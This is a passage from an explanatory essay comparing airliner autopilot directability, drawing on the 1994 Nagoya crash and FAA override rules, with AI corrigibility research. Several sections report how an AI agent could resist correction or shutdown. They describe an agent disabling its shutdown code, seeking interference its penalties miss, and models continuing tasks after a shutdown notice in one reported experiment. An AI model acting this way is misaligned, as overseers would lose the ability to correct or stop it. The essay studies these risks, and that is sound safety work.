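# Cockpit directability and the corrigibility problem: automation that accepts vetoes and changed goals

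## What it means to redirect a machine in mid-task

Directability is a user's ability to redirect an automated system fluently while it is working. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of the evidence for it comes from airline cockpits. Corrigibility is an AI system's tendency to tolerate or assist attempts to correct it, change its goal or shut it down. That term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in both fields want a machine that stops when a person vetoes its action and adopts a new goal when the person changes it, but they have worked mostly separately and with different machines in mind. An autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas alignment researchers worry mainly about systems that choose actions by how well those actions serve a goal, and for which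 a shutdown counts as a loss.

Suppose two airliners are landing on parallel runways in cloud, and one strays toward the other's path. The controller tells the crew of the other aircraft to turn immediately to a new heading and climb. Their autopilot is following radio beams down to the runway, so they have to break off the landing and give the autopilot a new path. Hollister, Rhoades and Lind (1998), in *Airbus 320 Performance During ATC-Directed Breakouts on Final Approach*, tested qualified A320 crews on this maneuver in a full-motion simulator. One standard way to break off a landing is to push the thrust levers to the takeoff/go-around setting, which adds power and switches the guidance to a preprogrammed go-around track. In 14 of the trials flown on autopilot, the crew entered the new heading before pushing the levers. The guidance then reverted to the go-around track, the aircraft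 rolled back toward it, and the crew had to enter the heading again, which delayed the turn by 4 to 18 seconds. The test criteria allowed an average of 8 seconds from the start of the controller's instruction to the start of the turn, and required every turn to begin within 17 seconds.

No equipment failed in those trials, and the autopilot accepted both the heading and the go-around. But the command to stop also set a new goal, and because that goal came second, it replaced the one the crew wanted. Practice in the simulator does not seem to have helped, since 11 of the 14 cases came in the second half of a session. Six crews described the problem in their questionnaires.

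### How an autopilot takes orders

A pilot flying on autopilot steers indirectly, by selecting targets such as a heading or an altitude on a panel. According to a diagram in AeroSafety World (2008), mode logic determines which targets apply, control laws turn them into pitch and roll guidance, and the autopilot, if engaged, moves the control surfaces. A mode is the setting that determines which target the autopilot follows and how it interprets the pilot's inputs. A separate function, the autothrottle, controls engine thrust.

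The stabilizer is the small horizontal wing at an aircraft's tail. The pilot or autopilot raises or lowers the nose by moving the elevator, the hinged surface along the stabilizer's rear edge. Trim is a slower adjustment that lets the aircraft hold its pitch without steady force on the controls, and on most airliners it tilts the whole stabilizer. Because the stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, a pilot may be unable to hold the nose down with the elevator if the stabilizer is trimmed far enough nose-up. This made recovery so hard in the 1994 Nagoya accident.

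Modes are a problem because the same input can have different effects in different modes. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked airline pilots in a simulator to descend in a mode that holds a chosen angle. On one approach the experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode, which holds a rate of descent, and the aircraft sank much too fast. Although the pilots had a head-up display and the ordinary instruments in front of them, 10 of the 12 failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had departed significantly from its glide path.

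### Seeing what the machine is doing, and changing it

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties, observability and directability, that designers have to build in from the beginning. Observability is how easily a user can see what an automated system is doing and what it will do next. Their account of directability stresses that users must be able to redirect the system "fluently". If a pilot can redirect a function only by recalling an unobvious sequence of inputs while another aircraft closes in, the function is barely redirectable in practice.

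*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots described automation that was strong, sometimes silent, and hard to direct when time was short. Woods and Sarter paraphrased the questions they kept hearing, including "What is it doing now?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" They use the term "automation surprise" for a situation in which the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. It begins when the crew misunderstands what the system is set up to do. A pilot may have made an entry that would have been right in another mode, or the system may have changed mode without a direct command because its logic responded to an earlier input or to outside conditions.

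Crews usually discovered the gap when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or through an altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the displays. By then, they could have little time left to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when a system acts without an immediately preceding command, its user has an incomplete picture of how it works, and the feedback about its present and future behavior is weak. They also distinguish observability from the availability of data. The cockpits they studied showed the active mode in small labels on the main flight display, but a pilot had to stare at those labels to catch a change.

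A crew that knows exactly what the autopilot is doing may still not know how to make it do something else. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long scenario on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. With the autopilot locked on to the runway's radio beams, they asked each pilot how to get out of approach mode if a controller ordered a new heading and altitude. The three ways were to push the go-around buttons on the throttles, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors (the displays that show the pilot where to steer), or retune a navigation radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that worked and at least one that did not. Most of these pilots had substantial experience on the aircraft. Most of the 20 handled routine tasks, such as changing a route, without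 difficulty; the gaps in pilots' knowledge concerned how the system behaved when plans changed.

### Why an off switch is not enough

Some pilot instructors told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn was when to turn the automation off. Woods and Sarter agree that users must be able to take over, but they argue that a system offering only "fully automatic or fully manual" supports them poorly. In automatic mode, the system does the whole job without using what the pilot knows, even though it performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee. A pilot who switches to manual, usually when the situation is already getting worse, must then do the whole job without the tools that would have helped.

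The handover itself can also go badly. An autopilot may compensate for ice on a wing without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of its authority, and then leave them with an aircraft already far out of balance. Trouble also increases the amount of monitoring and communication a crew has to do, so an awkward interface does the most harm when the crew has the least capacity to deal with it. Woods and Sarter instead want users to keep working with the automation by taking control of how it solves the problem, whether by specifying a decision in detail or by broadly correcting the course of the solution. They concede that supporting this whole range is difficult.

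Flying by hand has advantages for a maneuver that lasts a few seconds. In the climbing breakouts that Hollister and colleagues ran under the procedures then in force, turns began after an average of 7.3 seconds on hand-flown approaches and 10.9 seconds on autopilot approaches. But that comparison does not test taking over from the autopilot, because the crews who flew the approach by hand had been flying all along. Crews who began on autopilot disconnected it before the turn in only 21 of 176 trials, too few for a separate analysis, and most plainly preferred to leave it on. The figures are a reason to keep a quick way to take manual control, but they do not show that a crew who switches off the autopilot in mid-approach does better than one who can redirect it cleanly. A pilot who switches it off must then bring the aircraft to the new heading by hand.

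Much the same complaint has come up again about AI agents that write software. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, say that current agents leave users with a false choice between full autonomy and constant supervision. They define steerability as an agent's ability to expose and respond to human control signals throughout a task, and they propose a way to measure it:

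$$S(H,C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}(\tau', \tau^*_u)\right]$$

Here a user *H* makes an intervention *u* while agent *C* is working, at a point where the agent has offered a choice. The agent then takes the sequence of actions τ′, and τ*<sub>u</sub> is a reference sequence showing the change the user intended. The score is the average similarity between the two. It is useful because it measures what happens after a command, not just whether the system accepted it, so the A320 trials with the lost heading would score badly even though the autopilot accepted every input. The reference sequence is hard to specify in open-ended work, because somebody has to decide what the right response to the interruption would have been.

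### The four conditions of corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) addresses a different worry, that an agent may resist correction. Suppose an agent picks whichever action maximizes the expected value of a utility function *U*, a numerical score for outcomes. Its programmers realize that they wrote down the wrong function and want to replace it with *U*\*. Outcomes will usually score lower on *U* if the agent stops maximizing it. So by default the agent has an incentive to prevent the correction, even if it can work out that the programmers meant *U*\* all along.

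"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) defines an agent as corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive the programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

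The first condition has a direct counterpart in the cockpit. Pilots expect the autopilot to give up control when they disconnect it and to switch to a new target when they select one, and certified autopilots mostly do both.

AI deception has no real counterpart in the cockpit, since an autopilot has no model of the pilot's beliefs and nothing to gain by changing them. An autopilot that silently holds an iced-up aircraft level still misleads its crew about as effectively as a lie would, but the remedy is better feedback, since there is no motive to correct.

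Warnings are a partial counterpart to repair and notification. When the A320 autopilot disconnects, lights flash and an alarm sounds. Other failures are much harder to notice. When Sarter and Woods cut the signal for the glide slope, the beam that gives the correct angle of descent, the guidance bars disappeared from the main attitude display and the aircraft kept descending at its current rate. The warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument, and some pilots took several minutes to realize what had happened.

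The last condition is the hardest to match, because no autopilot of this kind rewrites its own software or builds a successor. The closest equivalent is a mode change that removes options the pilot had a moment before, as when approach mode captures the beams and ordinary mode selections stop working. The designers chose to restrict the pilot's control in this way, and the manual describes the restriction.

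Soares and colleagues say that it is easy to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. In their view, the difficulty arises only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people who might press the button. Conventional autopilots are far from capable of this, so an autopilot accident can show how a veto fails in practice, but it cannot be evidence that machines have an incentive to defeat vetoes.

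The two literatures also disagree about how far human control should depend on the machine's cooperation. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues say that agents must be directable, and they recommend enforceable limits on autonomy that people can change at any moment, without rewriting code or needing the cooperation of the component under control. Soares and colleagues doubt that such limits would hold against a very capable system. They also think it unwise to build a system with an incentive to resist, even if it cannot act on it, and would prefer that the incentive never arose. Klein and colleagues want people and agents to be able to direct each other, and want agents to take part in negotiating goals when circumstances change, whereas corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it covers only the programmers'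 control over the machine.

### Who gives the correction

In the cockpit, a pilot makes the correction during the flight, and it has to work within seconds. The pilot changes a target, not the design. In the 2015 account of corrigibility, programmers make the correction, and they may want to change the system's goals entirely. An aircraft's design can also change, but that is work for the manufacturer and the regulator on the ground.

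In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) looks for goals that would lead an AI to accept changes requested through designated channels, and wants those goals to allow interruptions in the middle of an action as well as updates during training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, lists four parties who may have a claim on what an agent does: the developer, the organization that deploys it, the operator and the end user. It distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone.

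By that standard an autopilot is submissive. It follows the heading on the panel regardless of who turned the knob or why. The people involved check whether an instruction is authorized. Once per session in the second phase of the A320 study, the controller deliberately gave the breakout instruction with the wrong call sign to test whether crews were reacting without listening. Every crew waited to act until the controller repeated it correctly. An AI agent that takes instructions from several parties, with no crew in between, would have to do some of that checking itself.

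### Kinds of command and kinds of failure

"Correction" covers several different acts, and a system may handle one of them well and another badly.

| Command | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stops an action or switches a function off | A pilot disconnects the autopilot |
| Override | Acts against an engaged function without first switching it off | A pilot pulls the throttles back while the autothrottle is still engaged |
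| Redirection | Replaces or changes the goal while the system keeps working | A pilot selects a new heading and the autopilot turns to it |
| Redesign | Changes the system's rules or what it is built to pursue | Engineers rewrite the go-around logic so that it keeps a heading the crew has just selected |

Disengagement, the switching off of an automatic function, can result from a veto or happen automatically when the system detects a fault. The breakout from final approach requires a veto and a redirection within a few seconds of each other. The A320 handled each properly when it came alone.

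A command can fail in three ways. The first is that it has no effect. If a 737-300 pilot presses the approach key again after the autopilot has captured both beams, the aircraft continues down the glide path. Six of the 20 pilots whom Sarter and Woods questioned expected that key to take them out of approach mode.

Machine learning can lead to the same result in another way. A learned agent follows a policy, usually a trained neural network, that turns what it observes into actions. Goal misgeneralization occurs when such an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although that goal coincided with the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed place and, after someone moved the coin, skillfully made its way to the wrong position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022)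 adds that this can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly and the feedback in training was accurate. A robot that keeps to its old task after a new instruction may have this problem without any motive to defy anyone. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a related problem, "structural incorrigibility", in which a system that modifies itself loses the capacity to learn from human correction, also without adversarial intent.

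Opposing a command is different, because the system works against it, though only by fixed logic. Sarter and Woods asked their pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle engaged. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the throttles back, selecting reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving toward takeoff thrust, so it would push the throttles forward again unless the pilot held them back.

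A system resists when it works against a command because being stopped would lower its expected score. The clear case would be an agent that disables its own shutdown code to keep earning reward. Whether anyone has yet observed such resistance in a language model is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which three of thirteen models usually kept solving math problems after a notice that their next request would trigger a shutdown. He also reports that clearer instructions about how to comply removed the behavior in a follow-up test of three leading models, so at least some of it may have been due to uncertainty about which instruction took priority.

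Opposing and resisting could look identical to a person at the controls, but the difference matters to whoever has to fix the system. Engineers can change the one rule that makes an autothrottle oppose the pilot, and it will not find another way to do so. But Soares and colleagues expect that penalizing one form of interference would lead an agent whose goals are at stake to search for forms that the penalty does not cover.

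## The Nagoya crash of 1994 and the autopilot override rule

On April 26, 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, stalled on approach to Nagoya, Japan, and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. For about half a minute, the autopilot had been flying a go-around, the maneuver for abandoning a landing, while the first officer pushed the control column forward to land. The autopilot opposed him because it followed fixed logic, like the 737-300's autothrottle in an abandoned takeoff, and not because it had malfunctioned. The accident was one of several that led regulators to write rules for what an autopilot may do when a pilot acts against it.

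### The last 100 seconds

The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the flight from its voice and data recorders. The first officer had switched off both autopilots and was following the glide path by hand, with the runway in sight. At 8:14:05 p.m., at about 1,070 feet, he triggered the go-around lever, which sits below the thrust lever's knob. Pilots pull it with their fingers in the same direction they pull the thrust lever to reduce thrust, and the investigators thought he might have mistaken it for the autothrottle disconnect button. Thrust increased, the flight director switched to go-around mode, and the aircraft leveled off at about 1,040 feet, above the glide path.

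The captain noticed at once. He told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and said, "disengage it." He also told him to get back down to the glide path, so the first officer kept pushing the column forward.

At 8:14:18 someone engaged both autopilots. Neither pilot announced it, and the Commission could not determine who had done it. *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, attributes it to the first officer. The crew may have meant to select land mode and let the autopilots fly the aircraft back to the glide path. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too.

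While the first officer's push moved the elevator nose-down, the autopilot's automatic trim moved the stabilizer nose-up, from −5.3 degrees to its limit near −12.3 degrees, in about 18 seconds. Meanwhile, the first officer reduced thrust and the aircraft started descending again, which may have looked like progress. The captain told him to push harder and twice said that they were still in go-around mode. At 8:14:49, at about 700 feet, the first officer disconnected the autopilots. Two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Disconnecting the autopilots had stopped the automatic trim but left the stabilizer where it was.

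Speed was falling and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was rising. When the angle passed 11.5 degrees, at about 570 feet, it triggered alpha floor, an automatic protection that applies full thrust to keep the aircraft from stalling. The A300's engines hang below the wing, so a surge of thrust also pitches the nose up. The captain took over, pushed the column to its forward stop and pulled the thrust back, but the aircraft began to climb. He gave up on the landing and applied go-around thrust, which raised the nose further, to almost 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled, peaked at about 1,730 feet and hit the ground at 8:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever.

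### Why the elevator was not enough

The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so one degree of stabilizer does much more than one degree of elevator. When the autopilots engaged, the elevator was at 3.5 degrees nose-down. By the time the stabilizer had reached its limit, the first officer was holding 8.5 degrees. When alpha floor triggered and the thrust came on, he was holding 9.9 degrees, which left him only a small margin. At first the two surfaces had roughly canceled each other out, so the flight path gave little sign of how much nose-down control he had already used.

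The heavy column should have been a clue, and the first officer seems to have reacted normally, by trying the electric trim switch. Each control column has one, and it moves the stabilizer to relieve the load. The voice recorder picked up the sound of the switch three times while the autopilots were on, but the switch had no effect because the system blocks it while the autopilot is flying.

The trim warning did not help either. On the A300, a tone sounds only when a pilot moves the stabilizer with the electric switch. The FAA explains that the design silenced the tone while the autopilot was in command. The remaining cues were an indicator and a pair of trim wheels on the center pedestal, outside the view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in a dark cockpit. The aircraft also had no warning that the pilot and the autopilot were giving opposite pitch commands.

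The first officer could have vetoed the automation by pressing the disconnect button before the stabilizer had moved far, and either pilot could have done so by turning a trim wheel by hand, which disconnects the automatic trim. The electric trim switch also worked again once the autopilots were off, but the captain used it only in short bursts. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission inferred from this that he did not know how far the stabilizer had moved.

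The captain knew the mode, since he read it from the display and said it aloud. But he and the first officer apparently did not know how to leave it. On this aircraft, pressing the land button does not cancel go-around mode. A pilot first has to select another lateral mode and another vertical mode. The investigators concluded that the first officer had probably just pressed the land button. If so, the autopilot did not respond to his attempt to redirect it while its trim opposed his override, and the crew saw that the aircraft would not go down. Sarter and Woods had found the same kind of gap in knowledge among 737 pilots.

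### The exception for landing and going around

According to the FAA, the A300's autopilot disconnected when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force to the control column in every mode except land and go-around. In those two modes, the pilot could move the elevator against the autopilot, but no amount of force would disconnect it, and the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer.

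According to the operating manual, this override was there to protect the pilot if the autopilot behaved abnormally. The designers assumed that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long. The manual also cautioned that the autopilot would keep trimming against the pilot, which could become hazardous in land and go-around modes. This was the hazard that killed the people on Flight 140, and the manual's caution amounted to an instruction to pilots not to do something the column allowed.

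Pushing the control column had very different effects in different autopilot modes. While the autopilot was capturing the glide path or the beam that marks the runway's centerline, a pilot could press on the column to help it, a function Airbus called supervisory override. In cruise, enough force disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode, the autopilot trimmed the aircraft against the pilot's push. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the crew's experience of supervisory override might have led them to believe they could overpower the autopilot at any stage of an approach. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s and may have expected the A300 to behave like them.

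### Three earlier incidents and a deferred fix

The exception came from an earlier modification. In 1985 an A300 crew pushed against an autopilot that was holding altitude, and the trim ran to its nose-up limit. Airbus then modified the autopilot to disconnect when a crew applied 15 kilograms of force, except in go-around mode and in land mode below 400 feet. French regulators approved the change in 1988, and the Nagoya aircraft was built with it. Two more crews then had the same problem in go-around mode.

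| Incident | What the crew pushed against | How far it went | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985, A300 | Altitude hold at 4,200 feet, while they were trying to keep descending | Speed fell to about 119 knots, then the nose rose to 24 degrees | A mode change let the trim run nose-down, and the crew's push then disconnected the autopilot |
| January 1989, A300, Helsinki | Go-around mode, after the captain triggered the levers by accident | More than 35 degrees nose-up, 94 knots | The captain turned the trim wheel by hand |
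| February 1991, A310, Moscow | Go-around mode, after a controller had ordered a go-around | About 88 degrees nose-up, 30 knots, then repeated stalls and steep climbs | The crew cut thrust in a dive and then trimmed nose-down without meaning to |

The Moscow incident also shows that a disconnect threshold is not enough by itself, because the autopilot can disconnect too late to be safe. During the go-around, the crew held the column forward until the stabilizer was at 12 degrees nose-up and the elevator at 14 degrees nose-down. As the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet, the autopilot switched to altitude-capture mode, and the crew's continued push disconnected it. The pilots were left with a badly out-of-trim aircraft at high thrust, and believed the autopilot was still on.

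On June 24, 1993, Airbus issued a bulletin with a second fix, which extended the 15-kilogram disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the fix would have prevented the abnormal trim at Nagoya, because the first officer's push would have disconnected the autopilots. But Airbus had classed the bulletin as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", and the FAA notes that Airbus gave operational benefits or passenger comfort as the reason for the change.

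China Airlines judged that the modification was not urgent. It could not modify the flight control computers itself, so it decided to have the change made the next time each computer went to Singapore for repair. The plan had some basis, since the airline had sent eight computers for repair in 1992, but it sent none in the ten months between the bulletin and the crash.

### What the investigators held against the crew, and against the design

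The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission criticized the crew at length. The captain's "disengage it" could have meant the autothrottle or go-around mode, and he did not check the display after each instruction to see whether the mode had changed. The first officer did not tell the captain that he could not change the mode or that the control column was abnormally heavy. The first officer was supposed to be flying, but the captain gave him so many instructions that he had little room to use his own judgment. The captain also took over late, and the crew then carried out the go-around incorrectly, for example by moving the flap lever several seconds late and further than the procedure called for.

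The Commission thought that neither pilot properly understood the automatic flight system, and it attributed this partly to the manual, whose explanations it found hard for pilots to understand. The airline had used a report on the Moscow incident in its training, but only before these two pilots were assigned to the aircraft. The first officer's record from a 1992 simulator course has a mark beside an item on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but the investigators could not establish what the instructor had shown him.

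The Commission also criticized Airbus and the French authorities. It said Airbus had taken years to respond to incidents that it should have treated as serious, and had told airlines what happened without explaining the technical background well enough. It said the French authorities should have pressed Airbus to act sooner. The FAA's case history describes the investigation as focusing mainly on crew error, which is true of much of the analysis, but the recommendations go well beyond crew error.

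In its *Safety Recommendations*, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission called for better training but explained why training would not be enough. People think less well under stress, the functions involved seldom come up in daily flying, and routine instruction can prepare a crew only so far. The commission asked Airbus to review the autopilot so that a crew could safely take control by applying force to the control column at any altitude and in any phase of flight. It also wanted protection against the trim running away during a long override, and an active warning when the stabilizer kept moving, whether or not the autopilot was on.

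The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made similar recommendations to the FAA, which writes the rules. The board wanted the A300 and A310 autopilots to disconnect under a specified input to the flight controls or the trim system, regardless of altitude or mode. In August 1994, French regulators required changes to the flight control computers, and in November the FAA gave US operators 60 days to comply.

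### Treating an override as normal

Those orders fixed only one family of aircraft. Section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations set the general US standard for autopilots on large airplanes. When Flight 140 crashed, the guidance on how to meet that standard was still the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968). The FAA replaced both in 2006. In the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), it cited Nagoya and other accidents, including a 1996 upset on an American Airlines MD-11. The captain had told the first officer to slow the descent, and the aircraft pitched violently enough to injure four people. The safety board then called for autopilots designed to prevent upsets when a pilot moves the controls by hand.

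The new rule applies to new designs and to some significant changes to old ones. Its current text is in *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, and its source note lists no amendment since 2006. Paragraph (l) addresses the Nagoya crash most directly: the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls.

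Much of the rule concerns transients, which are disturbances in the aircraft's path or controls that the crew's inputs and the surrounding conditions don't explain. A minor transient can slightly increase the crew's workload or cause some physical discomfort. A significant one can cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Engaging the autopilot or changing its mode must cause no more than a minor transient. Disengaging it must cause no more than a minor transient in normal conditions and no more than a significant one in rarer conditions.

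It therefore mattered whether an override counted as normal. Dassault, the French aircraft manufacturer, argued that it should not count as normal. The company supported reasonable protection against overrides but held the pilot in command responsible for knowing the system and using the proper procedures. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that several accidents and incidents of the previous 15 years had begun with an override, and that pilots do not always disconnect the autopilot first, whatever their training. A pilot may have to avoid another aircraft, or may want to "assist" an autopilot that seems to be performing badly. The FAA held that the result must be safe in both cases.

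Dassault was right about the procedure, but the FAA had the better argument, because pilots who make that mistake are the ones who need protection. The FAA's decision also contrasts with Hudson's reliance on designated channels for correcting an AI. The disconnect button is such a channel, and the FAA concluded that the aircraft must stay safe even when the pilot does not use it.

### How hard a pilot has to push

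The rule gives no figure for the force that should disconnect the autopilot. The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) provides guidance, describing one acceptable way to comply that manufacturers are not required to follow. It defines an override as an action the crew takes with the intention of preventing, opposing or altering what an engaged function is doing. The autopilot should disconnect under a "significant" force, one consistent with an intention to overpower it. The circular gives 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) as a level that certain aircraft use outside the approach, somewhat lower than the A300's 15 kilograms.

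A lower threshold can be less safe because a pilot climbing into or out of the seat may knock the column and disconnect the autopilot, which should not happen under the circular. Such a "nuisance disengagement" is a minor annoyance in cruise but could be dangerous during an automatic landing, since somebody has to take manual control immediately, close to the ground. The FAA has therefore accepted higher forces for some approach, landing and go-around operations on certain aircraft. A similar worry probably lay behind the A300's exception. A force threshold is in effect a guess about whether the pilot means to override the autopilot, and it can be wrong in either direction. By exempting go-around mode entirely, Airbus prevented accidental knocks from disconnecting the autopilot in that mode, but also ensured that it would stay engaged when a pilot deliberately pushed the column to veto it.

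The circular also deals with a pilot who pushes steadily but not hard enough to disconnect the autopilot. The force needed to disconnect it may differ from the force needed to move the elevator, so a pilot can be flying against an autopilot that stays engaged. Under the rule, this must not create a hazard either. For example, the FAA specifies that the automatic trim should not run so far against the pilot that the aircraft would move unacceptably once the autopilot disconnected, even if the pressure on the column is slow, small and unintentional. This trim requirement may well be the most valuable lesson from the four accidents and incidents, because it removes the danger without anyone having to find the right disconnect threshold. With it, the Moscow crew's aircraft would have been close to trim when the autopilot disconnected.

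A manufacturer may also build an autopilot that never disconnects under force, as long as overriding it is harmless even if the pilot suddenly releases the column. The circular allows a suitable alert and a crew procedure to provide some of the protection. It also does not require the column trim switch to work while the autopilot is on. Pressing the switch may disconnect the autopilot smoothly, or the design may block the switch, as the A300's did. The safety board had asked for more than that on the A300 and A310.

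The rule separately requires that pilots be able to move the thrust levers against the autothrust without excessive force and without creating a hazard. An earlier accident, mentioned in the FAA's account of Nagoya, shows why. In September 1993 the automatic system on an Air France Boeing 747 began a go-around at Tahiti while the pilot was trying to land. He held the levers back by hand, but one slipped from his grip and its engine went to full forward thrust. The aircraft left the runway and came to rest in a lagoon, with only four minor injuries. Under the FAA circular, autothrust may stay on during an override, but its response should not cause an uncontrolled change of thrust.

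### Stopping it quickly, and knowing that it has stopped

The rule begins with the veto because pilots should not have to fight an autopilot. Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel, and another for autothrust on the thrust levers. According to the FAA, a pilot should be able to find the autopilot control without looking and press it without shifting grip or nudging the wheel. Designers should also consider whether the pilot can still reach it when the wheel is far from its usual position or under heavy load, as it was at Nagoya. If the safety analysis requires a second way to disconnect, pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable.

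The control also has to be hard to press by mistake or confuse with its neighbors. The circular reports that pilots moving between aircraft types have mixed up the go-around button and the autothrust disconnect button. The Japanese investigators suspected that the same mix-up occurred at the start of the Nagoya sequence. Confusing these two buttons is especially bad because one switches a function off and the other gives the whole system a new goal.

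After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visible and audible warning that differs from every other warning in the cockpit. Under the circular, the sound should continue until a pilot silences it, for instance by pressing the disconnect button again. The rule also covers disengagement that no one ordered, which can happen silently on a badly designed system, as it did on Aeroflot Flight 593 a month before Nagoya.

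A warning at the moment of disconnection may come too late, so the circular has a provision nicknamed "Bark before Bite". Ice on one wing or unbalanced fuel, for example, can bring an autopilot near the limit of its authority without the crew noticing. The FAA therefore recommends a caution or warning whenever disengagement could leave pilots with an aircraft that takes exceptional skill or alertness to fly. It prefers that the autopilot stay on while the aircraft is out of trim. If the autopilot is designed to disconnect automatically for that reason, the alert should come early enough for the crew to get their hands on the controls and disconnect it themselves. The alert thresholds should also be high enough that crews do not come to regard the alert as a nuisance.

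The FAA has since amended the circular. The first change, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), removed references to an obsolete landing system and replaced the term "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring". It did not change the pages on overrides or early warning. The FAA lists *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) as active.

### Yielding to the pilot without taking a new goal

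The rule requires an autopilot to yield to the pilot, whether or not the pilot is right. A pilot can stop it with one finger or override it by pushing on the controls without disconnecting it first, and the aircraft must remain controllable in either case. In the terms Soares and colleagues use for corrigibility, the autopilot must tolerate correction, and it assists with it mainly by showing its state clearly. The override provision applies to the autopilot, whereas MCAS, the function at the center of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, moved the stabilizer while the pilots were flying by hand.

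The requirements for redirection are much lighter. The controls for selecting a heading or vertical speed must have clear labels where confusion is possible, mode changes must be smooth, and the display must show the current mode and any mode armed to follow. Under the FAA circular, the crew should also be able to tell when a mode they selected has failed to engage or when the system is departing from their commands. If two of their commands conflict, the interface should show the conflict and what the system is doing about it. These requirements mostly concern observability. They help the crew notice that the system has not adopted a new goal, but they do not require it to adopt one or limit how many steps the change may take.

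The circular would therefore still permit some of what trapped the Nagoya crew. It advises that an autopilot engage in a mode consistent with the flight director's, which is how Flight 140's autopilots came to engage in go-around mode, although it says designers should consider whether this could confuse the crew. A land button that cannot cancel a go-around could also be acceptable if the crew can see that it has not worked. The override provisions would not have applied to the A320 breakouts, because nobody was pushing against the autopilot when the crew's heading was lost.

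The rule largely leaves out longer-term goals. Its definition of a flight guidance system excludes flight planning and the construction of the flight path, which belong to a separate flight management system. The only part of that system it covers is the connection that carries commands to the autopilot. A crew who want a different route to the runway have to enter it in the flight management system, and section 25.1329 sets no requirement for how quickly or easily they can do that.

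## The Boeing 737 MAX and the dispute over calling it a corrigibility failure

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people on board the two flights died. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept trimming the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated a dangerously high angle of attack. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS trimmed it down again. Some people interested in AI alignment have called this a corrigibility failure, because the machine kept undoing its operators' corrections.

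### How MCAS worked

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) investigated the first crash. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the MAX's larger engines and their housings changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing added MCAS, which moved the stabilizer nose-down in that situation and made the control column heavier to pull. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel enough like the previous 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up.

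The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabilizer further at low speed. The stabilizer's full nose-down travel was 4.2 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could move it to its nose-down limit. At the rate KNKT gives, a full 2.5-degree command took about nine seconds.

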